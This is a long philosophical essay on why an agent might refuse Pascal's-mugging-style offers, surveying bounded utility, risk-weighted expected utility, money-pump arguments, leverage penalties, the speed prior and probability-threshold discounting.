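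An unsettled utility function doesn't by itself lead to refusal. If Freeman's offer has a 10^-30 chance of being real and his other premises hold, paying has the higher expected utility under the function n, but refusing does under n/(n + 10^20). The person can do either without going against anything they clearly value. A constructivist might then count a refusal as one more preference, and as a reason to attribute the bounded function to the person.

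Both situations differ from that of the agents in de Blanc's theorem, which have precise utilities but no finite expected utility for any action.

### Breaking completeness, transitivity or continuity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four main challenges to expected utility theory: infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Freeman's offer directly raises the first, but a person might refuse the offer because of any of the other three.

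Incommensurable goods are a problem for completeness. Someone choosing between a career in law and one in music may not prefer either. If they were indifferent, an extra dollar of salary would make them prefer the career that offered it. If it doesn't, they have what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap, meaning they haven't ranked the two careers, even as equals.

An agent with a preference gap between paying Freeman and keeping its dollar may still have the gap if Freeman lowers the price to 99 cents or raises it to $1.01. Such an agent may refuse, but it may also pay. Incomplete preferences therefore can't explain why everyone refused unless people also tend to keep what they have when they are unsure.

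An agent whose preferences aren't transitive can have a firmer reason to refuse. It can favor each of the devil's exchanges in Beckstead and Thomas's example, yet prefer one certain year of life to the final ticket, which has almost no chance of winning. It can also refuse to give a mugger a dollar for a tiny chance of an enormous prize. But a patient mugger could sell it a certain prize for the dollar, then offer to exchange that for a much larger prize that is slightly less likely, and repeat such trades until the agent held the gamble it had refused.

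Continuity rules out treating a risk as unacceptable however improbable it is. In Gustafsson's example, a person prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death to get the second bar. Someone who felt this way about losing a dollar would refuse Freeman unless the prize were certain. They would also never buy a stamp, because letters sometimes get lost. Maggie violates continuity too, but in a way that makes her more likely to pay a mugger.

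In defending continuity, Gustafsson argues that a rational agent doesn't pay a fixed amount for a chance of gain that a trader can make as small as they like, because the trader could then take the money while giving almost nothing in return. His argument covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. But if we apply the same principle to Freeman's game, an agent is irrational if it would pay a dollar no matter how small the probability that the offer was real.

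### Giving less weight to a small chance of doing well

Independence is the axiom that people most often seem to break when they avoid risk. Buchak describes two people who prefer a guaranteed $50 to a coin flip between $100 and nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory can represent Bob's preference only by treating him as if he cared less about the second $50 than the first.

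Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. The agent starts with the utility of a gamble's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r satisfies r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², small chances of doing better count for less, and a coin flip between $0 and $100 is worth $25 to someone who values every dollar equally.

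Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² plays a game that pays 2^N units of utility for N tails before the first head. It gets at least 1 unit. The chance of at least N tails is (1/2)^N, which has a weight of (1/4)^N, and the Nth tail raises the prize by 2^(N−1). The game is therefore worth

1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/16 × 2 + 1/64 × 4 + … = 1 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1.5

If the offer is real with probability p, every weight is multiplied by p², so the chance to play is worth 1.5 × p² units. If p is 10^-30, that is 1.5 × 10^-60 units, so the agent keeps its dollar.

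The agent's utility is unbounded, however, so a god could offer 4^N units instead. The Nth tail then raises the prize by 3/4 × 4^N, and this increase has weight (1/4)^N, so each tail adds 3/4 to the game's value. That value is again infinite, even after we multiply by p². The same problem arises for any risk function that gives some weight to every positive probability. A god who knows the function can make the Nth improvement worth at least 1/r(p/2^N), so that each one adds at least 1 to the total.

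This agent can do proofs and has a definite, unbounded utility function, yet it refuses Freeman's game with prizes of 2^N. It therefore does not fit the three-way claim unless "utility function" means only a function whose expected value the agent maximizes. In that strict sense, it has no utility function, and neither does the agent that follows Buffon's rule. But its values are still definite. Buchak proves that if preferences satisfy her own axioms, they determine the agent's probabilities, its risk function and, apart from the choice of unit and zero point, its utilities. Even a constructivist can therefore accept that the agent has a utility function.

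Pettigrew (2020) replies in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. One way to attempt this is to describe outcomes in enough detail that winning a prize in a risky game is a different outcome from receiving it for certain. In the 2^N game, the prize for N tails has a weight of 3/4 × (1/4)^N in Buchak's sum and an ordinary probability of (1/2)^(N+1). To keep the game's value at 1.5, we can give every prize, as won in this game, a utility of 1.5. These utilities no longer grow with N, although the utilities of the same prizes received for certain still grow without limit. In the 4^N game, the utilities of the redescribed prizes are 1.5 × 2^N, which do grow without limit. The agent makes the same choices under both descriptions.

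### When caution looks like a ceiling

An observer who assumes that everyone maximizes expected utility can mistake Bob's kind of caution for bounded utility. Buchak cites a theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000. Suppose someone would turn down a coin flip that loses $100 or gains $110, however rich they were, and never values an extra dollar more than the one before. If this person maximizes expected utility, they must also turn down a coin flip that could lose $1,000, no matter how much it could gain.

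The small refusals require the value of an extra dollar to fall to at most 10/11 of its previous level with each additional $210 of wealth. These shrinking values add up to a finite total, so no gain, however large, can be worth more to the agent than 2,310 times what one extra dollar is worth to them now.

Hardly anyone would turn down a coin flip to lose $1,000 or gain $1 billion. An agent with r(p) = p² that values every dollar equally refuses the small bet but accepts a coin flip that risks $1,000 for any gain above $3,000. Turning down small bets is therefore weak evidence that a person's utility is bounded.

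Unknown odds can also make people cautious. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg devised, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red than if it is black, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think black is more likely, so no single set of probabilities fits both choices.

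Nobody knows how likely Freeman is to be a god, but a dislike of unknown odds leads someone to refuse him only if they take seriously the possibility that he has no chance of being one. Suppose they consider a range of probabilities and judge each bet by the least favorable one. If the range includes zero, they keep their dollar. If it goes down only to 10^-100, the game still has infinite expected utility and they should pay.

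A more extreme agent would consider only the worst possible outcome and refuse every such offer, since paying could leave it a dollar poorer. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) develops a less crude rule that gives infinite weight to the worst outcome but still counts the others. An agent that follows this rule would refuse a mugger who named a single finite prize. Under one of Easwaran's example functions, however, the gains in Freeman's endless game also add up to infinity, so the agent has to weigh an infinite gain against an infinite loss, and the comparison is undefined.

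### Whether incoherence is a fault

The usual argument against incoherent preferences is that a trader can exploit an agent who has them, making the agent a "money pump". Gustafsson imagines an academic who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship. The dean charges $20 for each change to a preferred contract, so after three changes the academic has the original contract again and is $60 poorer.

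A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that the victim behaves as if each choice were the last. Someone who looked at the whole series of offers could avoid the loss. Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this version of the money pump, and gives another that works against people who plan ahead.

In the new version, the academic can pay $20 at the start to keep the full professorship and end the offers. If they decline, the dean offers them the associate post. If they decline that too, they choose between the assistant post and the full professorship. They know they would choose the assistant post at the end, so they would accept the associate post at the second step. Their choice at the start is therefore between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20, and they pay. They could have kept the full professorship without paying by declining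 every offer.

A similar argument works against agents that violate independence. The economist Maurice Allais devised two choices, each between two gambles, and many people choose in a way that violates the axiom. The table shows how an agent with r(p) = p² values the four gambles if $1 million is worth 1 unit of utility to it and $5 million is worth 2.

| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value |
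|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million, 1% of nothing | 1.09 | 0.990 |
| 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The agent prefers the certain $1 million to the mixed gamble below it, but prefers the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities is consistent with both preferences under ordinary expected utility theory.

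Suppose this agent owns a guaranteed million dollars, and there is an 11% chance that a trader will come tomorrow and offer to exchange it for a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If the trader comes, the agent will accept, because it values the new gamble at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. Today, however, waiting for the trader amounts to taking the mixed gamble, which the agent values at only 0.990. The agent would therefore pay $1,000 today to keep the trader away, even though it could keep the full million by waiting and refusing the offer.

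The agent could decide in advance to refuse and stick to that decision. Gustafsson replies that if the agent still wants to accept when the trader arrives, refusing would go against its preferences. He adds that if it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it has conceded that the original ones were defective. Both replies assume that making a plan does not in itself give an agent a reason to follow it, which defenders of planning would deny.

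Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. Someone who hasn't ranked law and music might still exchange a job in law for one in music, and later exchange that for the same job in law at a slightly lower salary. In a forum post about AI, a critic of these arguments proposed a simple defense, which is to never accept an option worse than one already turned down. Under modest assumptions, this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, since it applies only where the agent has none.

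Gustafsson's argument for completeness assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available. If so, an agent can't use an option it turned down earlier as a reason for its choice now. But when an agent has no preference between two options, it seems reasonable for it to use its earlier choices to avoid a loss. The case for completeness is therefore weaker than the case against circular preferences.

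The critic also said that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximize expected utility or follow a plan that is worse than another by its own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, characterizes the preferences that a utility function can represent but isn't about exploitation. In reply, a reader proved a simple theorem that an agent must avoid certain cycles if nobody can pump it for money. The critic accepted the proof but noted that avoiding cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. The two largely agreed that completeness was the doubtful assumption, and the reader said that others had made this point before.

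The critic added that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms rely on completeness. This is true of his arguments for the versions of transitivity and independence that he needs for expected utility theory. But his argument against preferences like those in the table doesn't rely on completeness, so it still applies to Buchak's agent even if the critic's defense of incomplete preferences succeeds.

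Gustafsson's arguments concern only gambles with finitely many outcomes. If they all succeed, an agent with unbounded utility must rank the shortened version of Freeman's offer, with its 4 × 10^30 prizes, by expected utility, but it need not pay for the endless game. People who maximize expected utility can also suffer sure losses, as Lin did on her trip to Long Beach. Avoiding exploitation is therefore not a clear reason to prefer Lin's way of choosing to Buchak's when prizes have no limit.

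### How coherent people's preferences are

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky tested a version of Allais's choices on 72 people, using hypothetical amounts of Israeli money. Of these people, 82% chose a certain 2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400.

If winning nothing has a utility of 0, choosing the certain 2,400 implies that 0.34 times the utility of 2,400 is greater than 0.33 times the utility of 2,500. The other popular choice implies the reverse. 61% of participants made both choices, so no utility function fits their answers. The amounts were imaginary, and people might take more care with real money, but many later studies found similar violations. Economists have proposed many theories to replace expected utility theory. *Developments in Non-Expected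 Utility Theory* (2000), a survey, opens with the question of how many the reader can think of.

These results support the commenter's view that people lack utility functions in the strict sense, but give less support to his suggestion that this is why nobody paid. When Kahneman and Tversky offered a choice between 5 for certain and a one in 1,000 chance of 5,000, which has the same expected value, 72% chose the gamble. People who give extra weight to small probabilities should be easier to mug than people who maximize expected winnings. If incoherence explains why they turned Freeman down, it must be of a different kind, such as ignoring some possibilities altogether.

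Experimenters have also offered people short versions of the St. Petersburg game for real money, and the players' choices don't fit the theory that people maximize expected winnings. These choices are weaker evidence of incoherence, because someone who values each extra dollar less than the last could have a coherent utility function and still pay little to play.

The commenter who asked about a designed AI assumed that its designer had given it a well-defined utility function. Developers don't write one into a language model, but *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether one emerges anyway by checking whether a model's choices across many scenarios fit a single function. It reports that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. If this trend continues, incoherent preferences will become a less plausible explanation for an AI's refusal. The paper relies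 on the stated preferences of models from early 2025 or before, which might not match how later systems act. Coherent choices over a finite list of outcomes also can't show whether utility is bounded, because any such list has a best outcome. To test that, researchers would have to offer a model ever larger prizes at ever smaller probabilities and see whether it ever stopped accepting them.

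## Refusing because the probabilities are too small

An agent with coherent preferences and unbounded utility can still turn Freeman down if the probabilities it assigns to prizes fall fast enough as the prizes grow, because even an endless list of prizes is then worth very little to it. The three-way claim omits this explanation.

### Probabilities that fall faster than the prizes grow

A reader of Freeman's post asked why he shouldn't assign zero probability to Freeman having unlimited power. He wrote GOD(N) for the claim that Freeman is a god who can grant at least 2^N units of utility. A god who can grant a larger amount can also grant a smaller one, so the probability of GOD(N) cannot rise as N increases. The reader suggested a probability of 4^-N.

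Suppose that N tails win a prize worth DUT × 2^N if Freeman is powerful enough to deliver it, and nothing otherwise. The outcome with N tails then adds this much to the expected utility of paying:

(1/2)^(N+1) × 4^-N × DUT × 2^N = DUT/2 × (1/4)^N

The total is DUT × (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …), or two-thirds of DUT. The bet is worth about 67 cents, so the agent keeps its dollar. Even this figure favors Freeman, because 4^-N equals 1 when N is 0, which means the agent is certain he can deliver a prize worth a dollar.

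Freeman can't fix this by raising the prizes. A promise of 2^N units is worth at most 4^-N × 2^N = 2^-N units, and this limit shrinks as N grows.

This agent has a well-defined, unbounded utility function and can prove everything in the calculation. It also maximizes expected utility, so it is an exception to the three-way claim even under the strict definition of a utility function. It rejects premise 2, that the offer has a positive probability of being real, because the offer requires a god who can deliver every prize. Such a god satisfies GOD(N) for every N, so the probability that he exists must be below 4^-N for every N, which makes it zero.

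Critics objected that if someone initially assigns a claim zero probability, no evidence can ever change their mind. One asked what the reader would do if a well-supported theory of physics implied GOD(N) for every N. The reader accepted that no finite amount of evidence would move him and saw no problem with that for this claim. Another participant pointed out that probability theory has to assign zero to some logically possible outcomes anyway. For example, if someone flips independent fair coins forever, the chance that none lands tails is zero.

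Freeman told readers that they could assign zero probability to his being a god, and added, "In practice, I highly recommend that choice." But he thought a universal prior would give the claim a positive probability. A fairly short program can describe a god who stops time, reads the state of the universe and writes a new one. Describing a god whose power runs out at some particular enormous N may take a longer program.

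The reader's probabilities therefore depend on the size of a promise, even if it is simple to describe. The number 2^(10^10) takes only a few characters to write, so a universal prior might penalize a promise of that size by a factor of 2^-100, whereas the reader penalizes it by 4^-(10^10). An agent can give every computable environment a positive probability and still have tails this thin, but only by violating de Blanc's assumption that a program can compute a lower bound for each of these probabilities.

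The reader wrote that "gigantic promises undermine their own credibility," but admitted that he had no formal rule for this. Without one, it is hard to say why the probability should fall as 4^-N in particular, except that the sum then converges.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested, in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post about the mugging, that the probabilities are small because very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a very large number of others. *Pascal's Muggle* develops this into a "leverage penalty", under which the chance of being able to affect n people falls in proportion to 1/n. Yudkowsky assumes that at most ten people share responsibility for an event and that each person's fate depends on at most ten such events, so a person chosen at random has at most a 100/n chance of deciding the fate of n people.

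The penalty applies to the number of people an agent can influence rather than the number who exist. A universe with 10^100 people may be quite likely, but any given person in it is unlikely to be one of the few who decide what happens to the rest.

Suppose we apply a penalty of exactly 1/n to Freeman's game, where each unit of utility is one happy life and a dollar is worth one unit. The outcome with N tails contributes (1/2)^(N+1) × 2^-N × 2^N = (1/2)^(N+1). These contributions add up to 1, so the game is worth exactly the dollar it costs.

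A mugger who names a single prize does better against this agent. If he promises to save n lives and the agent gives him a 1/n probability of doing so, the agent expects to save one life for five dollars, which is a bargain. Other possible muggers offer other numbers of lives, and each adds about one life to the expected total, so the total still diverges.

Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity. A hypothesis that takes L bits to state and gives the agent power over n people then has a probability of about (2^-L)/n, so it contributes about (2^-L)/n × n = 2^-L lives to the expected total. The sum of 2^-L over all programs is at most 1, so the expected total is finite however fast n grows.

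He also describes a multiverse that would match these probabilities. Each possible universe has a share of reality that depends on the length of its program, and that share is split among everything inside it. He presents this very tentatively, and his argument assumes that each universe contains finitely many things or that there is some other way to divide its share.

The leverage penalty does not cover every bet. Hanson's argument counts people, or more generally the events that a choice can affect, while Freeman states his prizes in utility. UN(100) could be a world in which one person has one afternoon that the reader values at 2^100 dollars. The rarity of powerful positions does not make such an afternoon improbable.

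Christiano raised a different difficulty. If 3↑↑↑3 people could exist, they could all be in ordinary situations and make the same decisions for the same reasons. Someone who treats their own choice as determining what all of them do faces enormous stakes even when choosing a sandwich, although none of them has special leverage.

The leverage penalty is better interpreted as applying to anyone present where so many lives are at stake, including bystanders. A commenter under *Pascal's Muggle* asked about the other people on the street, who have no power over the mugger's n lives. If the penalty applied only to the person making the decision, bystanders would perhaps be free to believe the mugger, but one who stepped forward to interfere would gain leverage and have to stop believing him, which is absurd. Bystanders at such an event are almost as rare as the person making the choice, so they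 should be almost as surprised to find themselves there.

### How the leverage penalty responds to evidence

Yudkowsky shows that a penalty of 1/n still allows people to believe that they are important, for stakes up to the size of the visible universe. In his example, the 100 billion humans who have ever lived decide the fate of 10^80 centuries of future life. He puts the prior probability of being in that position at around 10^-68, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Looking around a room supplies far more than that, if hardly anyone else in the history of the universe has similar experiences.

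Refusing because the probability is too small is harder to defend when the payoff is larger. In Yudkowsky's story, a mugger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives, a googolplex, for five dollars. When the victim refuses, the mugger tears open the sky to reveal an image of himself at a keyboard. The victim still doesn't believe him, because no experience could overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. It would always be more likely that the victim's neurons had rearranged themselves to produce a false impression.

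A few days later, the victim, a physicist, rejects a colleague's simple theory of dark energy. The theory fits all the telescope data, but it also implies that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex of people.

Yudkowsky later noticed that the victim could respond to the mugger's evidence without believing him. If the sight in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is telling the truth, seeing it raises the probability that he is from 1/n to 10^9/n. The expected number of lives saved rises from one to a billion, whatever n is, so the victim should pay. If the victim also applies a complexity penalty of 2^-300, the same sight raises the expected number only to about 5 × 10^-82. The mugger would have to supply about 300 bits of evidence to raise it to one life, however many lives he promised.

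This seems a sensible way to act, but Yudkowsky found the reasoning "a bit suspicious" because the victim hands over the money while still almost certain that the mugger is lying.

It is also doubtful that people hold such low probabilities. If the mugger took someone through other dimensions for several days and everything happened as he predicted, they could still suppose that they were a Boltzmann brain, a brain that random movements of particles have assembled, complete with false memories. One estimate puts the probability of a given piece of matter forming such a brain at about one in e^(10^66). Anyone who would come back believing the mugger instead must have started with a higher probability for his story than for the Boltzmann brain explanation. Even allowing for how unlikely the brain is to have these particular memories, both probabilities are vastly higher than one in a googolplex.

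Yudkowsky answers that imagined evidence doesn't count. He would refuse the mugger today, but if the sky opened he would pay and conclude that he had been wrong to start with such a low probability. He compares this to someone who gives a theorem a probability of 50% and then sees a lemma that makes it obvious. Their axioms implied the theorem all along, but nobody can work out everything their beliefs imply.

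Yudkowsky admits that revising the prior is incoherent but thinks it acceptable for a mind with limited computing power. That is reasonable advice for a person, but an AI designer would need a rule for when the machine should revise its prior and by how much. Yudkowsky doesn't give one and describes the whole problem as "wide-open".

### Penalizing long computations

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber reached similar probabilities from a different starting point. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), he imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs all possible universes on a powerful but limited computer. The programmer would use the fastest method available, so observers would most likely find themselves in a universe that is quick to compute. The resulting distribution is called the speed prior. Its basic condition, which Schmidhuber gives in *The New AI* (2003), is that everything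 a computer cannot produce within t steps has a total probability at most proportional to 1/t.

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies a version in which a program of L bits that takes t steps has a weight of (2^-L)/t. If it takes at least n steps to simulate n happy days, the program adds at most (2^-L/n) × n = 2^-L to the expected number of happy days. These contributions again sum to at most 1 over all programs. Freeman's god can stop time for the people inside his universe, but this doesn't save the computer any steps.

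The speed prior also gives some support to the reader who didn't mind a probability of zero. A program needs at least n steps to print n symbols, so any particular series of n symbols has a probability of at most 1/n. Any endless sequence therefore has a probability of zero, even the true one. Yet Filan and colleagues prove that predictions based on their prior are nearly as good as those of the standard universal prior when the data come from an efficiently computable source. If the source is also deterministic, the number of mistakes grows no faster than the logarithm of the sequence's length. An agent can therefore give some infinite claims zero probability and still learn about the world.

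The speed prior helps only if value takes time to compute. Suppose an agent's utility is the number that appears on a screen, in whatever notation. A program can print "10^10^10" almost at once, so its weight isn't nearly small enough to offset the utility. Even larger numbers have equally short names, and the sum of weighted utilities diverges again. A participant in one forum discussion said that the speed prior avoids de Blanc's theorem because nobody can calculate a lower limit on a program's weight without knowing how long it will run. That argument doesn't apply to this agent, because the programs that print short names for huge numbers are known to finish quickly.

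Evidence affects the speed prior much as it affects the leverage penalty. The prior penalizes a universe that needs 10^80 steps by about 266 bits, and an observer can easily gather enough evidence to offset that. No observer could ever gather enough to offset the penalty on a universe that needs a googolplex of steps.

Schmidhuber also predicted from the prior that large-scale quantum computation would not work well. As far as anyone knows, the number of steps an ordinary computer needs to simulate a general quantum computer roughly doubles with each additional quantum bit. If large quantum computers do work, a defender of the prior could measure speed on a quantum machine instead, but would then have to explain why that is the right machine for assigning probabilities.

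### A chance process that fixes its own probabilities

In 2012 Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson raised a problem for attempts to keep expected utility finite by choosing the right beliefs. They hold that a rational agent should stay open-minded about factual questions its evidence hasn't settled, including whether an action might set off a chance process with the prizes of the St. Petersburg game. Such a process would fix the probability of each prize, so the agent couldn't assign lower probabilities to the larger ones.

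Suppose an agent gives a probability of 10^-30 to a process that pays 2^N units for N tails. The probability of winning at least 2^100 units is then at least 10^-30 × 2^-100, which is more than 4^-100. The reader's limit fails at N = 100 and at every larger N, and the expected utility is infinite. To keep his limit, he has to give the process a probability of exactly zero, even though it needs only a coin and a way to pay.

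Hájek and Smithson use the Pasadena game, which Hájek devised with Harris Nover. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n flips, the player wins 2^n/n dollars when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. The contributions to the expected winnings are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. In this order they add up to about 0.69, but in other orders they can add up to any number. The game's expected utility is therefore undefined, as is that of any action with a positive probability of leading to it.

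An agent that combines the chances of the process with a leverage penalty would have strange beliefs about coins. Suppose that N tails create a world of 2^N people and that Yudkowsky's picture of a divided reality is literally true. The person who sets off the process has a share of (1/2)^(N+1) × 2^-N in the world with N tails. These shares add up to 2/3, and the share for heads on the first flip is 1/2, so this person should give heads on the first flip a probability of (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4. The expected number of people is now finite, but only because the person no longer gives a fair coin equal chances of heads and tails. The speed prior gives the same answer if N tails require 2^N steps. Yudkowsky worried that his proposal might imply something "crazy" about reasoning from one's own position in the world.

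Hájek and Smithson propose giving the game an indeterminate probability, a range from zero up to some positive number. The upper end means the agent doesn't rule the game out, and the lower end allows it to make decisions as if the game were impossible. An agent that judges bets by the least favorable probability in the range will keep its dollar, but it needs a reason to act on the zero. If it instead prefers one action to another only when every probability in the range favors that action, it won't be able to choose.

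### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Other philosophers let the agent believe in tiny chances but not act on them. Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues that for every gamble there is a probability so small that a rational agent need not consider outcomes less likely than that, because no practical decision requires infinite precision. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, goes further and says people should treat very small probabilities as zero. He puts his own threshold at about one in two quadrillion, far below Buffon's proposed one in 10,000.

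An agent can ignore probabilities below a threshold without believing that they are zero. It can give Freeman's god a probability of 10^-20, raise it when the sky opens, and start to take him seriously once it passes the threshold. The agent knows the small probabilities and ignores them on purpose, unlike a machine that rounds them to zero because it can't store them.

But the agent no longer maximizes expected utility, so, like Buffon's follower, it has no utility function in the strict sense. A defender of the three-way claim could therefore count its utility as undefined, but couldn't do the same for an agent that uses a thin-tailed prior.

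Suppose Freeman's offer has a 10^-9 probability of being real and the agent ignores every outcome less likely than 10^-15. The probability of N tails is 10^-9 × (1/2)^(N+1), which is above the threshold only up to N = 18. The agent therefore counts 19 outcomes, each of which adds 10^-9 × DUT/2 to the bet's expected value, for a total of about 10^-8 × DUT. If the agent gave the offer only a 10^-30 probability of being real, it would ignore the whole game.

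The threshold always leaves a finite number of outcomes to add up, but it doesn't make the agent refuse every mugger. If a god with a probability of 10^-9 offers 10^10 dollars for heads on the first flip, that outcome has a probability of 5 × 10^-10 and adds five dollars to the bet's expected value. To exclude it, the agent has to raise the threshold above 5 × 10^-10, and would then ignore some risks that engineers and insurers take seriously.

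### How to divide the outcomes

Whether an outcome falls below the threshold depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. For example, a free lottery might have 10^16 tickets, each winning a different prize of at least a million dollars. Each prize has a probability of 10^-16, so an agent with a threshold of 10^-15 ignores all of them and sees no value in a ticket that is certain to make it rich. If the agent instead treats "at least a million dollars" as one outcome, that outcome has a probability of 1 and the agent doesn't ignore it.

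Cibinel (2023), in *A Dilemma for Nicolausian Discounting*, uses the existence of such lotteries to argue that people who ignore small probabilities need a way to tell which ones they may ignore. (The title refers to Nicolas Bernoulli, an early supporter of the idea.)

One method is to rank all the results from worst to best and ignore only the two ends. An agent with a threshold of 10^-15 ignores the best results up to a total probability of 10^-15, and does the same with the worst. Dividing the outcomes more finely makes no difference, because the threshold applies to their total probability. In the lottery, the agent ignores ten tickets at each end and counts the rest. In Freeman's game, if the offer has a probability of 10^-9 of being real, the chance of at least 20 tails is just below the threshold, so the agent counts about 20 outcomes and still values the game at about 10^-8 of DUT.

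In Buchak's theory, this rule corresponds to a risk function that is zero for every probability below the threshold. A god therefore can't restore the infinite sum by offering larger prizes, though he can against an agent with r(p) = p².

### How ignored risks add up

Even if an agent has a good way to divide the outcomes of one choice, ignoring small probabilities can still go wrong over many choices. Suppose a button pays one cent per press and has a 10^-16 chance of killing the person who presses it. Someone who ignores chances below 10^-15 considers only the cent and keeps pressing. Their chance of surviving 10^16 presses is only about 37%.

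Isaacs (2016), in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected*, argues that Smith's rule either violates dominance reasoning or permits people to take arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. Smith replies by questioning whether Isaacs can appeal to infinite decisions, and argues that the implication isn't undesirable anyway.

A more natural reply is that the person should judge the whole series of presses at once. The chance of death is then 63%, far above the threshold, so they won't press the button 10^16 times. But the rule doesn't determine which choices to judge together, so the problem of how to divide up outcomes is only replaced by the problem of how to divide up choices.

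The difficulty is worse when the choices belong to different people. Suppose eight billion people each have a button that carries a 10^-16 risk of killing everyone. Each person may ignore that risk, but if all of them press, the combined risk is about one in 1.25 million. If each person should instead count everyone else's presses, the same might be true of muggers' offers. A payoff too unlikely for one person to consider may be above the threshold for a large enough group of people who receive similar offers.

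Kosonen (2024), in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps*, shows that agents who ignore small probabilities violate independence and continuity, and that a trader can exploit them. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below 10^-15, and a fair coin will decide whether it gets an offer. If the coin lands heads, the agent can take either a dollar or a 1.5 × 10^-15 chance of 10^30 dollars. That chance is above the threshold, so the agent would then take the gamble.

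Before the flip, however, the agent's chance of winning the prize is only 7.5 × 10^-16, which it ignores. It would therefore pay a cent now to commit to taking the dollar, although it could choose the dollar later for free. Kosonen considers several ways to avoid such losses and concludes that the argument from independence makes ignoring small probabilities less plausible. As with Buchak's agent, someone who can make a plan and stick to it avoids the loss, if having made the plan gives them a reason to follow it.

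A sharp threshold is also timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. If a chance of 1.01 × 10^-15 counts in full and a chance of 0.99 × 10^-15 doesn't count at all, no increase in the prize can make up for the slightly lower chance. A gradual threshold has the same problem, because the agent must still ignore some positive probabilities completely. If it gave every positive probability some weight, a large enough prize could always outweigh its dollar.

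Tarsney (2025) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that this kind of trouble affects every version of the view that a sure good always beats a tiny enough chance of something better. He shows that the view, in its general form, conflicts with three principles: preferences should not run in a circle, they should respect a minimal form of dominance, and any outcome can be made better or worse. A person with bounded utility could reject the last principle, but someone who values each extra happy day equally can't.

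Tarsney doesn't conclude that everyone must chase tiny chances. He suggests that people who dislike both extremes should have incomplete preferences, leaving the sure good and the remote chance unranked. Someone who did so could refuse Freeman without setting a probability threshold, but would be equally free to pay him.
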